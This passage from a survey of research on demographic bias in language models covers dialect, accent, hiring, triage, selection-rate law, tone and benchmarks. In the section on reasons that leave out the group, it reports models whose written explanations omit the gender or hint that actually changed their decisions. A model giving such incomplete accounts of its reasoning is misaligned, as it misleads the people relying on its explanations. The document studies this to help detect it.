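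Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to Nigerian English and to housing. They gave ten open-weight models 260 statements in four versions and measured the probability the models assigned to adjectives describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Nigerian Pidgin is a widely spoken vernacular that many people look down on, and Nigerian Standard English is the variety used in schools and offices. Comparing the two helps separate a reaction to Nigerians from a reaction to low-prestige speech.

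Their averages report good and bad adjectives separately. Subtracting the change for good adjectives from the change for bad ones shows which way each dialect moves the balance, relative to standard American English:

| Dialect | Tenant | Neighbour | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

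The figures are in natural logarithms, so 0.31 means that bad adjectives gained about 37% relative to good ones. African American English did worse in all three settings. Pidgin made both bad and good adjectives more likely, and raised the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" by similar amounts. This looks more like confusion than a coherent stereotype, although a few words stand out, such as "foreign", which became more than twice as likely for a neighbour who spoke Pidgin.

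Abdullah and Orji conclude that models favour Nigerian Standard English in tenants and penalise it in neighbours and roommates, but their results don't support the claim about neighbours and roommates. They treat a drop in the average across all adjectives as a penalty, but almost all of the drop was in negative adjectives, which favours the speaker. The dialect effects were also only modestly larger than those in a placebo test, which replaced the dialects with statements about liking red or blue. Language models wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them.

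*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured a practical decision, which neither of these two follow-up studies did. It used 1,000 complaints by American consumers about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to sound like people of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, and were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Jev, a system that outputs probabilities instead of text, then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

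Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-class people did slightly better, but the differences in how often people got money were all within half a percentage point. All three systems reacted at least 49 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to changes in style, so they were not ignoring the text. This is reassuring compared with the trial results, but a language model generated the styles, so they may not match how such people write, and dialect was not among them.

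Individual decisions were less stable than the averages. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. For Jev, where Priest could trace the causes in detail, consistent effects of the writer's apparent background made up only about 1.6% of the variation between versions. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the paraphrase, the order of the options and random noise. Some rewrites also changed the facts despite the instructions. Two other models checked a sample and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites as materially different.

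Priest then had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This shrank GPT-4o mini's gap between education levels by 94% and its gap between social classes by 87%, and GPT-4o mini still responded to the facts as strongly as before. The same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps. It didn't make either system's individual decisions more consistent.

### Accents

People increasingly speak to AI systems, and speech recognition may treat them unequally before a language model receives any text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) measured how many words speech-recognition systems got wrong. One system from the Qwen family had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a rate of 19.0% for Indian accents and 7.5% for American ones. But the same Whisper model made almost three times as many errors for White speakers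 as for Asian speakers. If a hiring system transcribes interviews with similar disparities, some applicants' answers will reach the language model with more errors than others', and swapping names in the transcript will leave those errors in place.

Other systems process the sound directly. *VIBE* (2026) tested a range of these systems on real recordings and reported that the effect of accent depends heavily on the task. In one set of recordings, from 24 speakers, its measure of how much answers differed between accents averaged 8.25 for requests for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. Hiring showed the smallest differences, so a test limited to hiring would have understated the effect of accent on other tasks.

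### Clues in résumés and medical notes

The wording of a résumé can matter as much as the applicant's name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* compared résumés with stereotypically feminine or masculine descriptions as well as gendered names, titles and pronouns. In one example, Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while Ryan Allen was "technical" and a "technical lead". Their work history, education and skills were identical. Five models, acting as either a recruiter or a senior HR expert, all estimated average salaries 1% to 3% higher for the men.

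In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers varied the two kinds of cue separately. Changing only the name, title and pronouns raised the man's estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role, while changing only the descriptions raised it in all eight. In the four combinations where the name, title and pronouns had no clear effect, an ordinary gender swap would not have detected the lower estimates for applicants who describe themselves in a more feminine way.

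Whether this is unfair depends partly on the descriptions. "Technical lead" and "people manager" can be different jobs with different pay, so a recruiter might legitimately distinguish between them. A salary difference based on "decisive" versus "empathetic", another pair from the study, is harder to defend.

Medical notes also contain many social details. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, took 220 records from the Boston hospital whose data Young and Matthews used, and added one sentence at a time on one of 32 topics, such as insurance, housing or how the patient arrived. Each topic had two opposing versions, for example private insurance and no insurance. GPT-4o mini then rated the patient's urgency. The average rating differed significantly between the two versions for three quarters of the topics, whereas chance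 would produce a significant difference for only one or two.

Some of those differences are probably medically justified. One sentence says that the patient left hospital within the past two weeks, and another says that the patient smokes every day. A nurse might reasonably consider both facts. For other topics, both versions of the sentence moved the rating in the same direction, which suggests that the model reacted to the presence of an extra sentence and barely to its meaning.

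Zhang's argument about race is that the model rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent, and in the hospital's records White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same urgency level. White patients should then get more urgent ratings on average, by the formula at the start of this section. If the ambulance sentence moved 20% of patients up a level, and White patients were 10 percentage points more likely to arrive by ambulance, the share of patients moved up would be 2 percentage points higher for White patients.

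These figures are invented, because Zhang combined the two findings without measuring the gap itself. The comparison also relies on the urgency levels that nurses assigned. If ambulance arrivals influenced the nurses, patients with the same level may not have been equally ill. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and swapping "Black" and "White" in the note would not detect it, because the note would still mention the ambulance.

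### When hiring prompts become more realistic

Even an explicit cue that has no effect in a test can have one in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a prompt like those in earlier studies, containing a résumé, a name suggesting race and gender, and an instruction not to discriminate. Four open-weight models showed differences of less than 2 percentage points between Black and White applicants. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points.

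Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same details. The gaps always favoured Black applicants, and gender gaps always favoured women. The praise for diversity in Meta's description might have explained this, but removing it made little difference.

The effect was also hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

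Removing names didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured the résumés with Howard or Morehouse. College names also suggest prestige and much else, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

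Their method of correcting the bias supplies better evidence. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks compared these lists for prompts about people of different races, and found the direction u along which they differed most consistently. They then adjusted every list while the model was running:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the text lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups, where the adjustment places every text. The direction came from a separate set of prompts unrelated to colleges, yet the adjustment removed most of the college effect. This makes race a more likely explanation than prestige. Across all the tests, the adjustment cut gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

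Karvonen and Marks's results show that a low rate on one set of prompts is weak evidence of a low rate on another. They don't show that swap tests miss this bias, because Karvonen and Marks used swap tests throughout. Newer models may behave differently. The five that Vohra and Ravikiran tested in 2026 had no significant racial gaps when ranking applications of mixed quality, although the prompts were different.

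Results can also depend on whether a model evaluates people one at a time or together. Kondapally and colleagues found larger dialect gaps when a model rated both versions of a tweet in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by about half on average. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports something similar for accents. Accent had no significant overall effect in 2,880 separate ratings of the models' answers for helpfulness, but in direct comparisons between two answers, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time.

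A direct comparison may simply be a more sensitive measuring instrument, since it forces a choice where two separate ratings could both be 3 out of 5. But an employer who asks a model to pick the best of several candidates forces the same choice. (Two versions of one tweet side by side also make dialect the only difference on the page, which real candidates never do.)

Telling models to reason has also had mixed effects on dialect bias. In one test from *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a model told to think step by step rated speakers of standard English as trustworthy 14 times out of 15, but speakers of African American English only twice out of 15. On another task, the same technique produced identical job suggestions for both dialects. A tester therefore has to use the instructions that the employer or hospital will use.

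### Comparing selection rates

Records of real decisions include the effects of dialect, college, ambulances and everything else, whether or not anyone thought to test for them. The usual summary is the selection-rate ratio:

selection-rate ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Since 1978, US federal guidelines on hiring have included a four-fifths rule, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. A model that shortlists 60% of women and 90% of men because it penalizes career gaps has a ratio of 0.67, even if its flip rate is zero.

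The ratio equals 1 minus the gap divided by the highest rate, so the same gap matters more when few people succeed:

| Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.83 |
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0.67 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 0.80 |

The last row shows that a low flip rate can mislead even when the label is the only problem. A flip rate of 2% allows a gap of up to 2 percentage points between groups' success rates. That gap is relatively small when most applicants succeed, but it is enough to reach the four-fifths threshold when only one in ten does.

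The ratio can look acceptable even when refusal rates differ greatly. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, although the second group is refused five times as often. The ratio is also unreliable when the numbers are small. An employer who hires 5 of 25 men and 4 of 25 women has a ratio of 0.8, and hiring one fewer woman would lower it to 0.6.

The result for Priest's complaints is well within the rule. Money is awarded in roughly 9% of cases, so a gap of half a percentage point gives a ratio of about 0.94. Priest uses the rule only to judge the size of a gap, and notes that the guidelines themselves allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact.

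### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A swap test resembles a test for disparate treatment, because it checks whether the protected attribute itself changes the decision. It can't measure disparate impact, because that requires data on who applied and who succeeded.

The leading case is Griggs v. Duke Power, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. The rule excluded far more Black than White applicants, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance. The court held that the rule was unlawful even without an intention to discriminate. Changing the race on an application would not have changed the company's decision, since the rule depended only on the diploma and the scores.

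Under the version that Congress wrote into law in 1991, a disparate-impact case has up to three stages, and a flip rate doesn't settle any of them. The applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

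Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give these cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statute, and private lawsuits continued. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a joint claim that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on older people. Under California's rules on automated hiring, which took effect that October, a company's testing for bias, or lack of it, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

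New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year and to publish a summary. The summary gives selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The required figures don't cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

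For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference in the share of each group that an employer would choose. For example, two groups might have normally distributed scores with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 1.5 points above the average, it will interview 6.7% of the first group and 15.9% of the second, a ratio of 0.42.

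### Gaps with more than one explanation

A low ratio doesn't prove that a model is unfair, because the groups may differ in qualifications that matter for the job. A hospital might hire only licensed nurses, a requirement few people would object to. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women who apply have a licence, the ratio for women will be 0.63 even if every licensed applicant gets a job.

For the same reason, a ratio of 1 doesn't prove fairness. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified, and a model accepts every qualified man but rejects 10 of the qualified women because they are women. It accepts 50 of each, so the ratio is 1. A swap test on the women's applications would find the 10 flips, all against women.

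The obvious remedy is to compare only people with similar qualifications, which requires deciding what counts as a qualification. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a 2026 dataset called PopResume, which separates disparities that arise through qualifications from those that arise through demographic proxies. Many features could go in either category. For example, a degree from a particular college may be evidence of both an applicant's training and their race.

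Scores that a model assigns are especially hard to use as proof of a real difference between groups. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated transcripts of 99 job interviews from India and 95 from the UK. GPT-4o gave the two groups significantly different scores on all four qualities it assessed, and Gemini did so on three, in a pattern that favoured Western-style answers. The British interviewees may have given better answers, or the models may have given higher scores to a familiar style of self-presentation. Rescoring the Indian answers after rewriting them in a British style, with the content unchanged, would help to separate these explanations. It would not settle whether the employer should reward that style, which might be relevant to selling insurance in Leeds but not to writing software in Pune.

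## Unequal reasoning, tone and advice when the decision stays the same

A flip rate measures how often an answer changes from one category to another, such as from "hire" to "reject". But people mostly use chatbots to write free text, such as emails, stories and career advice. Scientific American reported an early example in which ChatGPT and Alpaca, a model from Stanford University, wrote recommendation letters for imaginary employees. Every employee got a letter, so no decision could flip, but the letters described men and women in very different language.

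Two runs of the same prompt almost never produce the same text, so a tester can't just count the letters that differ. The tester has to choose a quality to measure, such as warmth or formality, and check whether it differs more between groups than between runs of the same prompt.

### Differences beyond ordinary variation

Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, built this check into their measure. They had six models continue sentences such as "John is a man, working as a doctor" many times, and do the same for Jane. They then used GPT-3.5 to change John to Jane in the texts about John, so that both sets were about Jane. Any remaining difference between the sets came from what the model had written about each person.

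Let B be the average difference between a text from one set and a text from the other. Let V₁ and V₂ be the average differences between two texts within each set. Then

F = B² ÷ (V₁ × V₂)

If the name makes no difference, F is close to 1. Suppose the sentiment scores of two texts differ by 0.25 on average when the texts come from the same set and by 0.30 when they come from different sets. F is then 0.30² ÷ 0.25², or 1.44.

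The difference between the sets exceeded ordinary variation for every model except GPT-2. Larger models such as InstructGPT had smaller absolute differences but higher values of F, because their texts varied less from run to run. Texts that began with John more often contained phrases such as "sell stocks" and "designs buildings". Texts that began with Jane more often mentioned a husband, hobbies, or being caring and kind.

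F responds weakly to small biases, much as the flip rate does. If sentiment follows a bell curve in both sets and the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, F is only about 1.02. Comparing averages of 25 texts instead of single texts would raise it to about 1.5, and Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues also tried comparing groups of texts. F doesn't show who is portrayed less favorably. Because GPT-3.5 edited only the texts about John, any other small changes it made would add to the apparent bias.

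### User names in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can remember a user's name and use it in later conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, tested whether the name affects the answers. The researchers took the first message from real chats and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They couldn't replay whole chats because a different first response might have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six models and millions of interactions.

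A language model then compared the responses to men's and women's names and judged whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education to Mary and engineering to John might count as such a pair. But either user could get either answer by chance, so Eloundou and colleagues subtract the rate of reversed pairs:

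net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

As with the net shift, differences that arise by chance cancel out.

The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random English prompts, but higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity between genders or races. They also compared four models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The finished models had roughly 3 to 12 times less bias.

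These rates are low for any one user, but an average over all prompts can hide a task where the problem is 20 times as common. Eloundou and colleagues point out that the test also misses biases connected with how different groups write and what they ask about, because it changes only the name.

OpenAI has kept using the test. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, used over 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in the older GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o rated the answers given to users with typically male and female names. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the two models before it, or slightly better. OpenAI included the test again in its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, and its July report on GPT-5.6 also has a section on it.

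Because the prompts are deliberately hard, OpenAI divides the result by 10 to estimate bias in ordinary use. This assumes that, for every model, the hard prompts produce about ten times as much bias as ordinary ones. The estimate would be too low for a new model that had improved on the prompts that were hard for GPT-4o mini but was still biased on others.

### Tone in career advice

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, looked for differences subtler than harmful stereotypes. They sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, repeating each one with eight different descriptions of the user, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The descriptions combined two ages, two genders and two origins (US-born or immigrant). The prompts specified the format and approximate length of the answer.

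Neither model refused to help, so an audit of refusals would have shown no difference between groups. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" and scored each answer's sentiment with a standard word list. GPT-4's hedging averaged 0.40 for older US-born women, 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.77 for younger immigrant men. Llama's advice was less positive for older immigrant women (0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1) than for younger immigrant men (0.75).

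The differences in hedging are small in practice. The audit defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average it reports matches a whole number divided by 30, as it would if the figures were counts per answer. If they are, GPT-4 used 12 hedging words in 30 answers to older US-born women and 22 in 30 answers to younger US-born men, a difference of one word for every three answers.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Eight descriptions make 28 pairs, so testing two measures in two models takes 112 comparisons, and chance alone would produce five or six with a p-value below 0.05. The audit lists three, and the smallest p-value among them is 0.012, well above the cut-off of about 0.0004 that a standard correction for 112 comparisons would require. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues didn't apply a correction, and they describe the results as hypotheses for others to test. They also collected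 only one answer to each version, so they couldn't measure how much the tone varies when the same prompt is repeated.

Pooling the groups gives a slightly clearer result. If the averages are read the same way as before, GPT-4 hedged 81 times in 120 answers to younger people and 57 times in 120 answers to older people. The difference is 24, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 12 if hedging words occurred independently. An effect of age is therefore plausible, though the pattern was picked out after seeing the data.

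Even a reliable difference in hedging would need interpreting. "You could lead the next project" contains the hedging word "could" but may be encouragement. More cautious advice to someone at the start of a career might be condescending or sensible.

### Requests in a woman-associated style

A user's way of writing may affect the answer more than a stated gender does. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style added features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges, questions such as "isn't it?", words like "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely". The other style removed them. For example, one request read "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" without these features and "Let's compose an email together to arrange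 our mid-year appraisal with our team" with them.

Four models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Meta answered both versions. The woman-associated style generally produced plainer text with shorter words. With that style, GPT-4 also scored lower on a measure of formality based on the balance of noun-like and verb-like words (60.2 compared with 63.1 for emails, and 66.0 compared with 67.7 for job applications). In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field told the model to sign off with a typically male or female name. The name had no significant effect on any measure, so a name swap would have suggested that the model treated these requests equally.

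Van Koevering and Field argue that the models matching the style of the request can't account for the results, because a request's formality explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails. In Dunham (2026), *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, Van Koevering says that this matching accounted for at most a third of the differences in complexity, even where it was strongest.

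But a factor that explains little of the total variation can still explain the whole gap between the two styles. Emails differ in formality for many reasons, including their subject. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, a gap of 2.9 points between the styles explains only about 3% of the variation. Mirroring that explained 3.7% of the variation could therefore account for the whole gap. A more direct test would check how much of the gap remains among requests that are equally formal.

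The rewritten requests are also somewhat artificial. On a five-point scale of realism, human raters gave the woman-associated versions 3.35, the man-associated versions 4.33 and real requests 4.37. One rewritten request for a cover letter included both "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?". Few people write like that. The average gap between actual men and women depends on how much their writing styles differ. For example, if the full rewrite lowers formality by 3 points, and 20% of women and 10% of men write that way, the average gap is 0.3 points.

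Whether plainer text is worse depends on the reader. Van Koevering and Field asked GPT-4 which of two responses seemed to come from a more competent author. In 103 comparisons, it chose the response to the man-associated request 25 times and the other response 11 times, and called 67 a tie. The results for intelligence were similar, and those for seniority and power were closer to even. In Dunham's article, Van Koevering says the AI chose the response to the man-associated request "most of the time", which is true only if ties are excluded.

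The study doesn't show that the models inferred the user's gender. Using a small Llama model's internal activity, a simple classifier could distinguish the two writing styles with 98.8% accuracy and identify the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7% accuracy. Both signals were strongest in the same layer, but Van Koevering and Field found little interaction between them. A better check would be to remove an internal direction for gender, as Karvonen and Marks did for race, and see whether the effect of writing style shrinks.

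### How long a model reasons

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this reasoning can differ between groups even when the answer is fixed. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2026, adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. In that test, people sort words and faces by pressing keys as fast as they can. They tend to respond more slowly when they have to use the same key for categories that they don't associate with each other, such as women and careers.

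In one test, Lee and Lai told a model to always categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, then asked it to categorise "Steve". In the other condition, they reversed the rule. The instructions determine the correct answer in both cases, so they compared only how many reasoning tokens the model used to reach it. They ran ten such tests, with 20 phrasings of the question, on five models.

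OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more reasoning tokens when the rule contradicted the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B also used more in most tests, including all three about gender. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in the gender and race tests. For example, it used about 67 more tokens when the rule linked men with careers and women with family than when the rule reversed those pairings.

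These counts are good evidence that the pairing affects how the models process the task, but much weaker evidence of stereotyping. All five models also used more tokens when the rule linked flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which is not prejudice. A model that has learned which words usually go together may need extra steps to follow any rule that breaks the pattern.

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that would have this effect. Reasoning models form an immediate guess at the answer and tend to reason at excessive length when later steps conflict with it. If "Steve" suggests "career" but the rule requires "family", the model may go back over the rule. The first guess would reflect an association between men and careers. But the model followed the rule, and the test doesn't show what it would do if an employer asked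 whom to promote.

Safety training is another possible cause, since a model's reasoning may include tokens on whether to do the task at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 21% of requests, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of its refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype. Each model's reasoning was also longer in the condition with more refusals. Lee and Lai excluded refusals from the main comparison, but the remaining responses may also include reasoning about whether to refuse. Nearly all refusals were in the tests about race, so this explanation is more speculative for gender.

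Claude also recognised the test. Its reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test in about one in six of the texts that Lee and Lai analysed, and bias in 88% of them. Recognising the test doesn't straightforwardly explain the results either, because Claude mentioned it more often when the rule contradicted the stereotype, and its reasoning was shorter in those cases. Lee and Lai leave the cause open.

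Longer reasoning about one group isn't necessarily worse treatment. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning reduced bias on implicit association tasks by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect depended on the model and the kind of bias. A model that uses extra tokens for one group could therefore be overriding an association. To find out, a tester would have to read the reasoning and check the answers, but OpenAI doesn't show users o3-mini's reasoning.

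### Reasons that leave out the group

Testers who can see a model's reasoning can't safely assume that race and gender played no part in a decision just because the reasoning doesn't mention them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example of this problem from a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was 54, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was 26, enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems.

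| | Chose candidate A | Chose candidate B | Explanations that credited gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is a man, B is a woman | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| A is a woman, B is a man | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Swapping the genders lowered candidate B's chances by 44 percentage points, yet the model never gave gender as a reason in 100 trials of each version. One explanation favoured the younger candidate for her problem-solving skills when she was the woman, and another favoured the older candidate for her age and experience when the genders were swapped. Either explanation looks reasonable on its own, and only comparing the two versions shows that gender affected which explanation the model gave.

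More recent models can have the same problem, as Claude 4 Sonnet did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study. Researchers also test for it by adding a hint to a factual question, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B named it as a reason about 23% of the time and Gemma-4-12B about 12% of the time, after adjusting for changes due to chance.

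Luo and colleagues also told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. Among the answers that a hint still changed, the share that mentioned the hint fell to 2% for Qwen and zero for Gemma. Hints aren't demographic labels, but the result suggests that a model told not to discriminate may stop mentioning a demographic label while the label still affects its answers.

Their proposed remedy changes the answer to fit the explanation. A second language model lists the facts in the prompt, deletes those the explanation didn't cite as reasons, and asks the first model again. In the nursing example, the second prompt would omit the candidates' genders. On the questions with hints, the correlation between how much each part of the prompt affected the answer and how often the explanation cited it as a reason rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The method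 relies on the second model to judge the explanation correctly. It also keeps anything the explanation cites, including a job title or hobby that suggests the person's gender.

An explanation with no sign of bias therefore needs a swap test alongside it, because only changing the input can reveal an influence that the explanation omits. A low flip rate isn't enough on its own either. Mistral-7B wrote stereotyped reasons about people's education without changing its answers, and such reasons may harm the users who read them whatever the final answer. Neither check measures warmth, so a model could pass both and still write a colder letter for one group.

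### When the scorer is biased

Measures of warmth, formality or stereotyping depend on a word list, a classifier or a language model to score the text, and the scorer may react to the group as well. In symbols, with women and men as the groups,

measured gap = real gap + (scorer's average error for women − scorer's average error for men)

Suppose a model writes equally warm letters for women and men, but the scorer rates the same letter 0.05 lower when it is about a woman. The tester will report a 0.05 gap that the model didn't cause. If the model's letters for women were 0.05 warmer, the same scorer would hide the difference.

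Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues found an example of this kind of error when they took an insulting sentence about "the white man" and changed both uses of "white" to "black". A standard toxicity classifier rated the second version 14% more likely to be toxic and 43% more likely to be an insult. Their own measure therefore puts the same name in both texts before scoring them. Testers who can't do that can at least test the scorer by swapping the names in finished texts and scoring them again.

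A language model used as the scorer has the same problem, and so do the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. In Van Koevering and Field's study, GPT-4 rewrote the requests, wrote the responses and judged their authors, so its biases could have influenced every stage. It may also have associated formal writing with competence more strongly than a colleague reading the email would.

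Human ratings can partly check a language model's ratings of stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues found that their model's ratings closely matched people's judgements of gender stereotypes, but the match was weaker for race. For some other features of the text, the model consistently reported differences that people didn't see. A low rate of racial stereotypes in their study is therefore less certain than a low rate of gender stereotypes. They recruited equal numbers of men and women for the gender ratings and balanced the race ratings by racial identity. This prevents one group's views from dominating, but raters from every group could still overlook a stereotype they all share.

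## When the answer should depend on the demographic attribute

The compulsory draft in the United States has applied only to men. If someone asks whether John is liable for the draft, and a tester changes John to Mary, the correct answer changes too. The correct answers to many medical questions also depend on demographic attributes. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation of medical answers, tells its graders to flag both stereotyping and advice that is clearly unsafe for a patient's age, sex or pregnancy status.

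Garg and colleagues exempted pairs like these from their fairness condition. A tester who doesn't will give the best possible flip rate, 0%, to a model that ignores every label, although it must be wrong about either John or Mary. If the correct answers differ in a share d of the pairs, a perfect model has a flip rate of d, and a model that never flips can be right on at most

1 − d ÷ 2

of the prompts. With d at 20%, that is 90%, and the errors all concern people whose group mattered.

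US law generally requires a shop that bans headwear to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. In other cases, people disagree about whether the answer should change because the question is one of values. They disagree, for example, about whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts, and whether a White guest should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

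### Testing for difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. They built eight sets of questions that reward a model for noticing differences. Four sets are descriptive, with answers settled by facts or law, and four are normative, with answers that depend on values the benchmark's creators state openly. Many older tests fit neither category. One that asks a model to complete "The woman worked as", for example, doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

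Each set has 2,000 multiple-choice questions, which name two groups and offer a third option along the lines of "no difference". In half of them, one group is the correct answer, and in the other half "no difference" is. Let A be the number of difference questions on which a model picks the correct group, B the number on which it picks the wrong one, and C the number on which it picks neither. Let D and E be the numbers of equal-treatment questions on which it picks the first or the second group. Then

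difference awareness = A ÷ (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + D + E)

Suppose a model picks the correct group on 800 of the 1,000 difference questions but also singles out a group on 400 of the 1,000 equal-treatment questions. Its difference awareness is 0.80 and its contextual awareness is 800 ÷ 1,200, or 0.67. Random guessing scores one third on both measures. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of zero, and its contextual awareness is undefined because it never picks a group.

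Of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two older tests, DiscrimEval and BBQ, the second of which checks whether models fall back on stereotypes. Gemma scored between 0.95 and 1 and GPT-4o between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is best. On Wang and colleagues' new questions, both models rarely scored above 0.75 for either difference awareness or contextual awareness. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness.

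Wang and colleagues tried four instructions telling three larger models to be unbiased, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. With these instructions, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative questions, but they also led models to differentiate between groups where they shouldn't.

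The normative sets have some weaknesses as tests of judgement. In the affirmative-action set, all the difference questions concern well-paid jobs in which a minority group is underrepresented, while the equal-treatment questions concern badly paid jobs in which neither group is underrepresented. A model could therefore score well on this set by recommending help for Black workers in every well-paid job, without knowing whether they are underrepresented in it.

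### Newer models

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 250 questions from each set to newer models. They used 22 formats, which varied how the prompt listed the options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. The table shows the lowest and highest difference awareness across the formats:

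| Set | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious populations of countries | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
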